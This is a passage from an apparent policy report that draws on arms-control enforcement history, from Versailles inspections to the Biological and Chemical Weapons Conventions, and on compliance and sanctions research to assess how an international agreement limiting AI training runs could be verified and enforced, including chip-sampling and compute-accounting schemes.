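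Some violations were clearly deliberate. The army preserved its General Staff by spreading the work across other offices. It also arranged with the Soviet Union to build aircraft, test tanks and poison gas, and train pilots on Soviet territory, where the inspectors' right to go anywhere in Germany did not apply. Tanner writes that the secrecy of these projects kept the inspectors from finding hard evidence. Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that no significant violation went undetected, though they admit that violators may not have recorded everything. Both accounts can be true if the Allies knew roughly what was happening but could not prove it.

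### The Ruhr and Cologne

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany then refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors, and inspections almost stopped for nearly two years. The penalty for one violation made others harder to detect, as the snapback of UN sanctions later did in Iran.

A milder sanction was more successful. The inspectors returned in September 1924 for a general inspection that lasted almost five months. According to Tanner, Germany was complying with 95% of the terms. The Allies considered the remaining 5% serious enough that they delayed withdrawing their troops from the northern Rhineland, around Cologne, which had been due in January 1925.

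The Allies then took until 5 June to give Germany a detailed list of 13 violations, partly because they could not agree on a response. The charges concerned the police, short-term enlistment, unconverted arms factories and other matters. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that the Commission also accused Germany of secretly keeping surplus weapons and disguising the military training of young people. The Allies promised to leave once Germany had corrected the violations.

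In October the arms manufacturer Krupp began to demolish its large gun-making plants. A month later the Allied military committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch reported "genuine efforts" to disarm. The last troops left the Cologne zone in January 1926, although three disputes were still open, including the one over the General Staff. Keeping the troops there as a sanction had been easy for the Allies, and Germany knew what it had to do to make them leave. But the Allies were also negotiating the Locarno treaties at the time, in which Germany accepted its western borders, so the sanction was only partly responsible for Germany's steps to disarm.

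### The inspectors leave

In February 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that the Commission's withdrawal depended on Germany carrying out its obligations (Hansard, 1926). In December the Allies set a date for the withdrawal anyway, while still arguing with Germany about arms exports and new fortifications in the east.

Days earlier, the *Manchester Guardian* had revealed that the German military was producing aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and importing them. Tanner notes that the Allies took no action, even after the charges were publicly aired in the German parliament and the Soviets confirmed them. The Commission closed on 31 January 1927. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. The magazine said he knew this was untrue and that the Allies had settled for a "practical minimum"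 of German armament.

There was a case for settling with Germany, because the violations of the 1920s were not militarily significant by Nitze's later standard. Burns and Urquidi calculate that Germany's forces would have been smaller than its neighbours' even with twice the permitted men and equipment. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft, and in March 1933 it had only enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland. Rearmament did not speed up noticeably after the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll, whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, suggests several reasons for this, including the risk that foreign intelligence would notice, the fear of sanctions, and the many Germans who supported disarmament.

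Germany's early violations made later ones easier. In 1930 the head of the British army, General George Milne, judged that the German army was no threat to peace but was secretly laying the foundations for a large expansion. Tanner considers the illegal research and testing more serious than the illegally trained soldiers, because that work kept German industry from falling behind in weapons technology.

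The inspectors told the public little about any of this. The Commission's final report went to the League of Nations in July 1927 and stayed in its archives (Hansard, 1933). When a Belgian senator published parts of it in 1933, the newspaper report *Germany’s Obligations* summarised the Commission's findings: hidden weapons, a militarised police force, new fortifications, and training ultimately aimed at war.

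### The French dossier

After 1927 the League's Council could order an investigation in Germany by majority vote, but it never did. France kept sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the committee through which the Allies supervised the treaty. Britain refused to support the complaints because it thought the League was now responsible. The Conference dissolved in 1931.

The Allies still had good information. A British military attaché noticed that German troops were training with dummy anti-tank guns that had wooden barrels but real carriages, shields and sights. He estimated that a unit with hidden stocks of real barrels could arm itself within hours. In October 1933 the French General Staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, a figure that later evidence showed to be quite accurate.

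France had put its evidence into a dossier that summer and asked Britain to check it. The War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office did not answer for months. It was trying to save a disarmament conference in Geneva and hoped that a new treaty would legalise part of Germany's rearmament. In December the foreign secretary, John Simon, also objected that British information came from secret sources and could not serve as proof. In January the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries". France apparently dropped the matter.

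Simon's point about secret sources was a real difficulty, because with the Commission gone, no official body could establish a violation in public. But that difficulty does not explain why Britain would not confirm the French figures in private, as its own ambassador in Paris had suggested.

Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933 and decided late that year to triple the size of the army. He remained cautious at first because France could have responded to an open violation by occupying the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration that was due to vote on its future. The Saar voted to rejoin Germany, which took it over on 1 March 1935. Hitler revealed the existence of an air force on 9 March, and a week later he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men.

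Germany announced its rearmament openly, so nobody needed inspectors to detect it. Britain, France and Italy protested, and the League's Council condemned the announcement, but they imposed no sanctions. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the Versailles treaty allowed. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, again without a military response.

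Many British officials had come to think that the treaty was too harsh to be worth enforcing. The French, meanwhile, overestimated Germany's strength. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, a figure that included Nazi paramilitaries. The German army had only about 170,000 men by the end of that summer, and in March 1935 it was still smaller than the British or French army. An exaggerated account of a violation can therefore discourage the response it is meant to provoke.

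### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that its members deal with suspected violations through consultation. A government can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

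Violations are also hard to recognise. Roberts notes that the convention permits defensive work and that the line between defence and offence is unclear. A laboratory developing a vaccine against anthrax, for instance, may handle the same bacteria as one developing a weapon.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

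In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a story some Western scientists found plausible. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but no government took the case to the Security Council. In the 1990s, more than a decade after the leak, an American team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

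The United States weakened its position by making another accusation it could not prove. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded they could not trust American evidence, and that some may have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to punish anyone.

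In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and gave the first detailed account from inside Biopreparat, where he had directed an institute. The American and British governments now had a credible witness, but they raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev privately. They needed his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms, which a public confrontation could have jeopardized. Iklé's argument about the injured state's larger interests applies here too, although the violation was far more serious than the missing East German missiles.

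Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a process of mutual visits, which Roberts describes as an attempt to bring Russia into full compliance. Western experts visited several former Biopreparat sites, but Russia did not open its main military biological laboratories, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s. The Soviet Union and Russia never received a formal penalty for the largest known violation of the convention.

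Wasil and colleagues argue that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention, and they conclude that verification is essential for AI agreements. Inspectors might well have found Biopreparat sooner, and they could have examined the meat story while the evidence was fresh. But governments did little about the suspicions they had in 1980 or the testimony they heard in 1989, so inspections would have solved only part of the problem. Members later negotiated an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets.

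### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues say that the inspection can begin 12 hours after notification and that the inspected country cannot refuse it.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, on 21 August 2013 and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad. Within four weeks, Russia, Assad's main ally, had agreed with the United States on a plan to remove his chemical weapons, and Syria had applied to join the convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country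 in June 2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016.

This was partly prevention, because the government could not use chemicals it no longer had. But it had not declared everything, and it could still obtain chlorine, which the convention allows for industrial purposes. Chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014. In April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

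UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin in Ghouta within a month, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation that could name attackers. An OPCW team later took over this task. The table shows how long each took to attribute an attack to Syrian government forces.

| Place | Attack | Attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
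| Talmenes | April 2014 | August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| Sarmin | March 2015 | August 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Ltamenah | March 2017 | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Khan Shaykhun | April 2017 | October 2017 | 6 months |
| Saraqib | February 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma | April 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

Much of the delay was political. When the Security Council ordered Syria to disarm in 2013, it said it would impose measures if Syria disobeyed, but imposing them required a new vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, after the joint investigation had blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal in October and November. It objected, correctly, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, but they had other evidence, including samples. Russia was also protecting an ally it was fighting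 for.

The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. They suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW in April 2021, a year after its first such report and more than four years after the attacks that report covered. The suspension embarrassed the government, but Iklé had already doubted that condemnation would do a violator much harm, and Assad was fighting for survival.

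The United States responded much faster when it acted without a formal finding. It fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck other sites with Britain and France a week after the attack on Douma. The Security Council authorised neither operation. Chemical attacks continued after the first. Reports of them became much rarer after the second, but by then the Syrian government had recaptured most of the areas around Damascus and had less reason to use these weapons.

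When Assad's government fell to rebels in December 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that OPCW experts had found in its declaration were still unresolved. The new government promised in March 2025 to destroy whatever remained and let inspectors back in. By then, the OPCW had gathered information on more than 100 undeclared locations that might have played a part in the programme, though not all of them necessarily held weapons. Inspectors began visiting them, taking samples, collecting documents and interviewing people who had worked there.

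### Who has to agree to a penalty?

In each of these cases the violator benefited because several governments had to agree on a penalty after the violation. Disagreement could obstruct a penalty even when no government had a formal veto. In 1934, France did not want to go to the League without Britain's support, although Britain had no legal power to stop it. Voting rules can make such disagreements worse. In 1923 the Allies began requiring unanimity instead of a majority in the Control Commission's council, which allowed British officers to block its French chairman and slowed the inspections considerably.

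The OPCW imposed a penalty by majority vote despite Russia's opposition, but the penalty was weak. Countries that accept majority decisions tend to limit what a majority can do to them. The Security Council's permanent members accept its much harsher powers because each can veto their use.

Responses were more effective when governments had already largely decided what to do. In 1921 and 2013, the violator faced a specific threat that it could avoid by complying. The troops in Cologne would stay until the Allies agreed to withdraw them, so disagreement among them prolonged the sanction instead of preventing it. A snapback works the same way.

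At the Paris peace conference, France wanted the League to investigate automatically if Germany violated the treaty, but President Woodrow Wilson insisted on leaving the Council more discretion. An automatic investigation might have produced the public evidence that Simon said he lacked in 1933, but it could not have penalized Germany. The last Allied troops had left the Rhineland in 1930, and after the Saar returned to Germany, France could put pressure on Hitler only by sending its army across the border.

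## Do penalties explain why states comply?

Germany, Iraq and North Korea drew attention because they broke the rules, but most members of the NPT have never tried to build a bomb. Fear of a penalty may have deterred some of them, while others probably never wanted a bomb. Researchers disagree about how much of this compliance penalties explain, and the answer affects the design of an AI agreement. If governments generally keep their promises, an agreement can rely mostly on clear rules and regular talks. But a strict limit on AI training will need strong penalties if governments keep their promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

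### The managerial view

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argued that governments tend to keep their treaties and seldom break them deliberately, so penalties matter less than most people assumed. Political scientists call this the managerial view because it treats most violations as problems to manage.

They gave three reasons why states tend to comply. Governments save effort by following a rule they have already adopted, since officials have little time to recalculate its costs and benefits. A treaty also reflects at least some of a government's interests, because its own agencies argued over the text before it signed. Finally, officials feel obliged to obey the law. If there had been no ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence, the United States would have responded with a suitable military or political move. Building one in violation of the treaty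 would have angered Washington far more and endangered cooperation for years. But a government that obeys for fear of such anger is responding to a kind of penalty, so this example doesn't show whether governments comply out of obligation or fear.

Chayes and Chayes often blame unclear treaty language when governments break the rules. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which arguably complied, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar even further inland. The United States also tested the limits by covering missile silos with shelters during construction, although it had promised not to hide them deliberately.

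Other governments lack the money or expertise to comply. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, and a fine would not have given them the missing data. Compliance can also take time. The START treaty allowed seven years for its cuts in nuclear weapons, so a count after two years would have been weak evidence of whether either side meant to comply.

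Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. Most American police forces tolerate drivers who go slightly too fast, and a treaty can likewise survive some violations as long as they don't threaten its purpose. For serious cases, they recommend persistent questioning. The suspected government must explain itself, the others examine its excuses, and eventually it must either comply or defy the rule openly. They cite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as an example, although Washington was also withholding agreement to START at the time.

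Threats helped in some of Chayes and Chayes's other examples. Japan joined a temporary ban on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In the 1970s American pressure ended the construction of plants in South Korea and Taiwan that could have separated plutonium. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in serious cases but object to making it the usual remedy, because sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

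Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody has measured how often governments comply. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations obey almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and Chayes and Chayes ask how a researcher would test this. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the invasions against the peaceful borders. They therefore treat general compliance as a useful assumption, which some of their opponents share. Simmons, reviewing the research in 1998, cited Hans Morgenthau as accepting that compliance was fairly widespread, although Morgenthau thought states kept agreements only while it suited them.

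### Easy promises

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance was high but denies that this made enforcement unimportant. Governments choose their treaties, and they may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. The paper gives the analogy of a school board member who checks whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm by counting the wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces because it had less time to rehearse.

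A deep treaty is one that makes governments act very differently than they would have without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. A country that cheats gains for one period, then the other suspends the agreement. Sustaining a 5% tariff cut requires a suspension of two periods. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, but the pattern holds whenever temptation rises faster than the gains from cooperation.

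The early nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow fit this argument. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. SALT II would have allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Chayes later wrote that there had been few violations of the Cold War treaties despite their "shallow commitments", though Downs and colleagues would attribute the compliance to that shallowness.

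Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the INF Treaty and START, which required large cuts but contained no formal penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaties. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because they can always attribute compliance with a deep treaty to a change in what its members wanted. It also doesn't explain why the United States, whose political system had not changed, destroyed its missiles too.

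### Telling the two explanations apart

If the managerial view is right, governments should be able to accept much stricter limits without stronger penalties, whereas Downs and colleagues expect penalties to grow with the limits. The history of world trade agreements supports Downs and colleagues. Under GATT, the old trade agreement, a country could block a ruling against itself, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless the offender changes its policy or provides compensation. This shows that governments thought they needed stronger enforcement. It is weaker evidence that enforcement caused them to comply, because they adopted the deeper commitments and the stronger penalties together.

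Another test is why states violate treaties. Downs and colleagues point to the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which limited the size and number of warships. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed almost 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than their governments had announced. The treaty left some terms undefined, including "naval base", but that doesn't explain the excess weight, because navies know how much their own ships weigh. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it suspected. Better talks would have done little to prevent such violations.

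The ban on biological weapons allows a third comparison, because it was shallow for one superpower and deep for the other. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so joining required little change. The Soviet Union had a weapons programme and expanded it after joining. Neither ambiguity in the convention nor a lack of money explains a secret Soviet effort as large as Biopreparat. The reference agreement would likewise be easy to keep for a government that had always planned to train its models openly, while a government that wanted to hide a military project would be giving up much more.

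Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea with its ballast water, but captains often ignored them because nobody was watching. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without them, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The tanks also kept oil out of the ballast water, so captains could no longer break the old rule by discharging oily ballast. Monitoring, punishment and prevention all improved at once, so the case can't show which mattered most.

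Downs and colleagues concede at the end of their article that, in their view, new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They still prefer to study enforcement because governments know more about threatening sanctions than about changing one another's ideas.

### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known attempt to count successful sanctions. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases from 1914 to 1990, most of them unrelated to arms treaties. The economists gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and 40 cases, about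 a third, met that standard.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He found that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded. He regarded six as trade disputes and three as impossible to judge. His count would reduce the success rate from 35% to about 4%.

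Much of the disagreement concerns what sanctions are supposed to do. Pape asked whether they could replace military force, so he excluded cases in which force was decisive. Elliott replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other measures, and that sanctions can contribute to a result they could not have achieved alone. For a treaty, it is often more useful to ask whether sanctions contribute, because members can threaten several things at once. Pape's recount is still a reason to doubt that trade sanctions alone would make a great power give up an AI model it considers vital.

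Both counts also leave out most of the cases in which penalties work best. If a government complies because it expects sanctions, nobody imposes any and there is no case to count. Suppose 30 governments are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme, and the threat of sanctions deters 24 of them. The other six, which depend less on foreign trade, go ahead, and sanctions stop only one. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions would find one success in six, although the policy prevented or stopped 25 of the 30 programmes.

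The same record could appear even if the threat of sanctions had deterred nobody. If only six governments had ever been tempted, the researcher would still see six programmes and one success. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher has to compare governments that had reason to fear sanctions with similar ones that did not.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) tests whether the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made this threat much more credible. Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that those that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after the change. He also compiled American sanctions over nuclear programmes and found that, since the late 1970s, they had generally failed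 to stop programmes already under way. The governments that still sought a bomb were mostly isolated ones with little to lose from American sanctions.

South Korea and Taiwan, which Miller studied in detail, had started their programmes before the threat became credible. Both needed American protection and backed down under pressure. North Korea had no comparable relationship that Washington could cut off.

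Miller's comparison is better evidence about deterrence than a count of imposed sanctions, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection, which reduces their need for a bomb. The NPT also gained many members in the 1970s, and suppliers tightened their controls on nuclear exports. Because the study is about weaker states facing a superpower, it is stronger evidence for threatening a company or a small country that depends on American chips than for threatening China, which could retaliate.

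Chayes doubted that even well-targeted sanctions would deter leaders determined to build nuclear weapons, and noted that sanctions are evaded and are hard to sustain for long. This is compatible with Miller's findings, because determined leaders are those left after the threat of sanctions has deterred everyone else.

### Bombing nuclear facilities

A military strike can destroy equipment whether or not the target's leaders change their minds. There have been few such attacks on nuclear facilities, and several took place during wars that had other causes. Those wartime attacks include the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s.

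*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a 2010 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attack nuclear programmes or seriously consider doing so. It finds both more likely when the states involved have recently fought, when the target is highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests differ greatly. The targets are therefore unusually hostile, and their leaders may be especially determined to rebuild. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examines whether attacks slow the spread of nuclear weapons and finds that some delayed the target's programme. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from that of the surrounding war.

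The most disputed case is Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel destroyed in June 1981, before it started operating. Supporters of the attack argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium and that he might otherwise have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, including scientists who worked on the programme. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option but had no organised programme to build a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and the presence of inspectors and French technicians would have made it difficult to use for that purpose. The attack persuaded Saddam to start the secret enrichment programme, a much more determined effort that brought Iraq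 close to a weapon within ten years.

Saddam had shown interest in a bomb before Israel struck Iraq's reactor in 1981, and he might have committed himself to one later even without the strike. But Braut-Hegghammer's account shows how a strike can delay one route to a weapon while making the next one harder to detect. A state that bombed a data centre would face a similar risk, since the other side could move its remaining chips to a hidden site.

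### Good detection and poor repair

Two reviews of arms control seem to disagree about how well it works. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined monitoring under the NPT, the treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the bans on nuclear tests. He found that the strongest widely used monitoring system in each group had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Roberts (2001) wrote that governments had rarely restored compliance, except where a change of regime had made it possible, as in Russia.

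Both can be right because Baker counted the violations that inspectors or intelligence agencies missed, and Roberts examined what happened to the violations they found. Suppose a system detects 95% of violations and governments reverse a fifth of those. Its detection record is excellent, but only 19% of all violations are reversed.

The two reviews also cover different governments. Roberts was mostly concerned with violators such as Iraq and North Korea, which the available threats had already failed to deter. The strong systems in Baker's review also cover governments that never tried to cheat, perhaps because they expected to be caught. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT, none of which had a bomb before leaving the treaty. Detection, pressure and changes of mind may all have contributed to this.

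Baker's finding covers only known violations, and the strongest systems have rarely been tested. Even if there had been three attempts and inspectors had caught them all, the system could still be fairly poor, because one that catches only 37% of violations would catch all three about one time in 20. Baker describes the IAEA's Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. Governments also choose whether to accept it, and those with something to hide have a reason to refuse. Older and weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq before 1991.

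Roberts's conclusion also needs some revision. Iraq's nuclear programme had already ended when he wrote, with Saddam still in power, although Iraq looked like a clear failure at the time. Chayes thought that the presence of inspectors until 1998 had arguably contributed to Saddam's decision to give up his banned weapons. Libya abandoned its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, also without a change of regime, after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States. Both countries were much weaker than the governments confronting them, so these cases offer little reassurance about violations by a great power.

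### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger inspections?

If penalties are unreliable, negotiators might at least demand the best monitoring for the most dangerous weapons. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days studying this possibility and related questions at a research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, using its database of arms control agreements.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of verification measures, how much inspectors can see, and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions.

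| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 deal with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

The Open Skies Treaty scored almost twice as high as the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such results better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could demand equally intrusive inspections of each other, and each had a reason to. The Iran nuclear deal fits this explanation less well, because only Iran had to accept limits and inspections. Strong pressure on one country may also produce thorough verification.

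The scores depend on weights the team chose, which users can change in its online tool. They also measure a treaty's provisions, which can differ from what happens. The INF Treaty ranks third although Russia later broke it, and the Iran deal ranks fourth although the United States left it while Iran was complying. None of the six features measures what happens to a violator, so the scores cannot show whether penalties improve compliance.

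Two other teams at the event looked at who carries out the checks. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verification measures. In agreements between two parties, the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more parties, an international body did the checking in almost half the cases. International bodies were also responsible for nine of the 13 measures for investigating a suspected violation, where a neutral finding is especially useful.

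The teams drew different advice from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would first have governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, think a treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate from the start. They expect it to have trouble hiring, since international inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need frequent revision as the technology changed. For the reference agreement, which has only two members, the record supports mutual inspection, although that leaves no neutral party to judge disputes.

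Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments have tended not to request a special inspection when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove one source of delay, but the suspected government could still refuse to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993.

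## How soon could a prohibited AI training run be detected?

Unusual computing activity can trigger an inspection only after someone notices it. How long that takes depends mostly on where the training run happens. At a data centre that inspectors know about, a cheating government has to lie about what its chips are doing. It might report the run as climate modelling, or declare one run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP as two smaller ones. At a hidden data centre, it declares nothing, and its rival has to find the building, the chips or somebody willing to talk.

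### False declarations at known data centres

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that developers' reports about their own systems do not replace outside oversight. Much of the research on how outsiders could check such reports builds on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed for data-centre chips. It has four steps:

1. Software built into each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. It stores a *hash* of the copy, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the copy. The developer keeps the copy itself.
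2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.
3. For each hash, the developer produces a training record, which contains the data, the settings and the weights saved along the way.
4. The developer and the inspectors check together that training according to this record would have produced the logged weights. If so, the record shows how much compute the run used.

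The copying has to happen at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to construct a false record that leads to exactly the logged weights, since the data and settings almost completely determine the weights. He considers this plausible but not proven. Splitting a run in two would not help a cheater much, because the later run's record would have to begin with weights that the earlier run produced.

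A government that holds its own chips could probably defeat the logging software, so inspectors look for the physical damage that most such attacks leave. A harder problem is that the same chips also do other work. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate. The parties would therefore have to exempt some chips from logging, and a cheater would want to use those.

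### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips carries evidence and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose a government has 100,000 registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. *f* is then 0.1, and examining 22 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run, while examining 44 gives a 99% chance. If the same 10,000 chips are scattered among a million, *f* falls to 0.01 and inspectors must examine 230 chips for a 90% chance.

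Some chips used in the training run will hold no evidence of it. In Shavit's example, each chip logs its weights about once every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips would log nothing over 30 days. This lowers *f* from 0.1 to 0.095 and raises the required sample from 22 chips to 24.

Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP hidden among ten million H100s. He expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors would be enough. Smaller runs would require far more inspectors. For runs of 10^25 FLOP on chips three times as fast, he estimated 232, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, which roughly doubles the number inspectors would have to examine.

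### Why the evidence usually comes late

These figures give the chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Evidence comes late partly because an undeclared run breaks no rule until it passes the threshold, so weights logged before then don't prove a violation. A run that stops just above the 10^26 FLOP threshold spends almost no time in violation, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find a chip that logged its weights during that time. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the threshold.

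An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but large training runs waste much of that capacity, so we assume they use 40% of it. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s then lasts 58 days, and the evidence could arrive as late as day 88.

Inspectors can get earlier warning by using a lower compute threshold and sampling chips continuously, as Shavit suggests. If they required records for every run above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a run on the same 100,000 chips would cross that threshold after six days, 23 days before it reached 10^26 FLOP. But inspectors would have to examine roughly five times as many chips, and many lawful projects would have to keep records for them.

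Researchers have since worked on a method that could give a warning during the run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors repeat a sample of the registered work, and the operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip time is too small for a violation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. If a data centre with 100,000 of these chips left 5% of its chip time unexplained, a forbidden run of that size would take 19 months to complete in the unexplained time. Inspectors could raise the alarm as the unexplained hours accumulated, without having to find the run itself.

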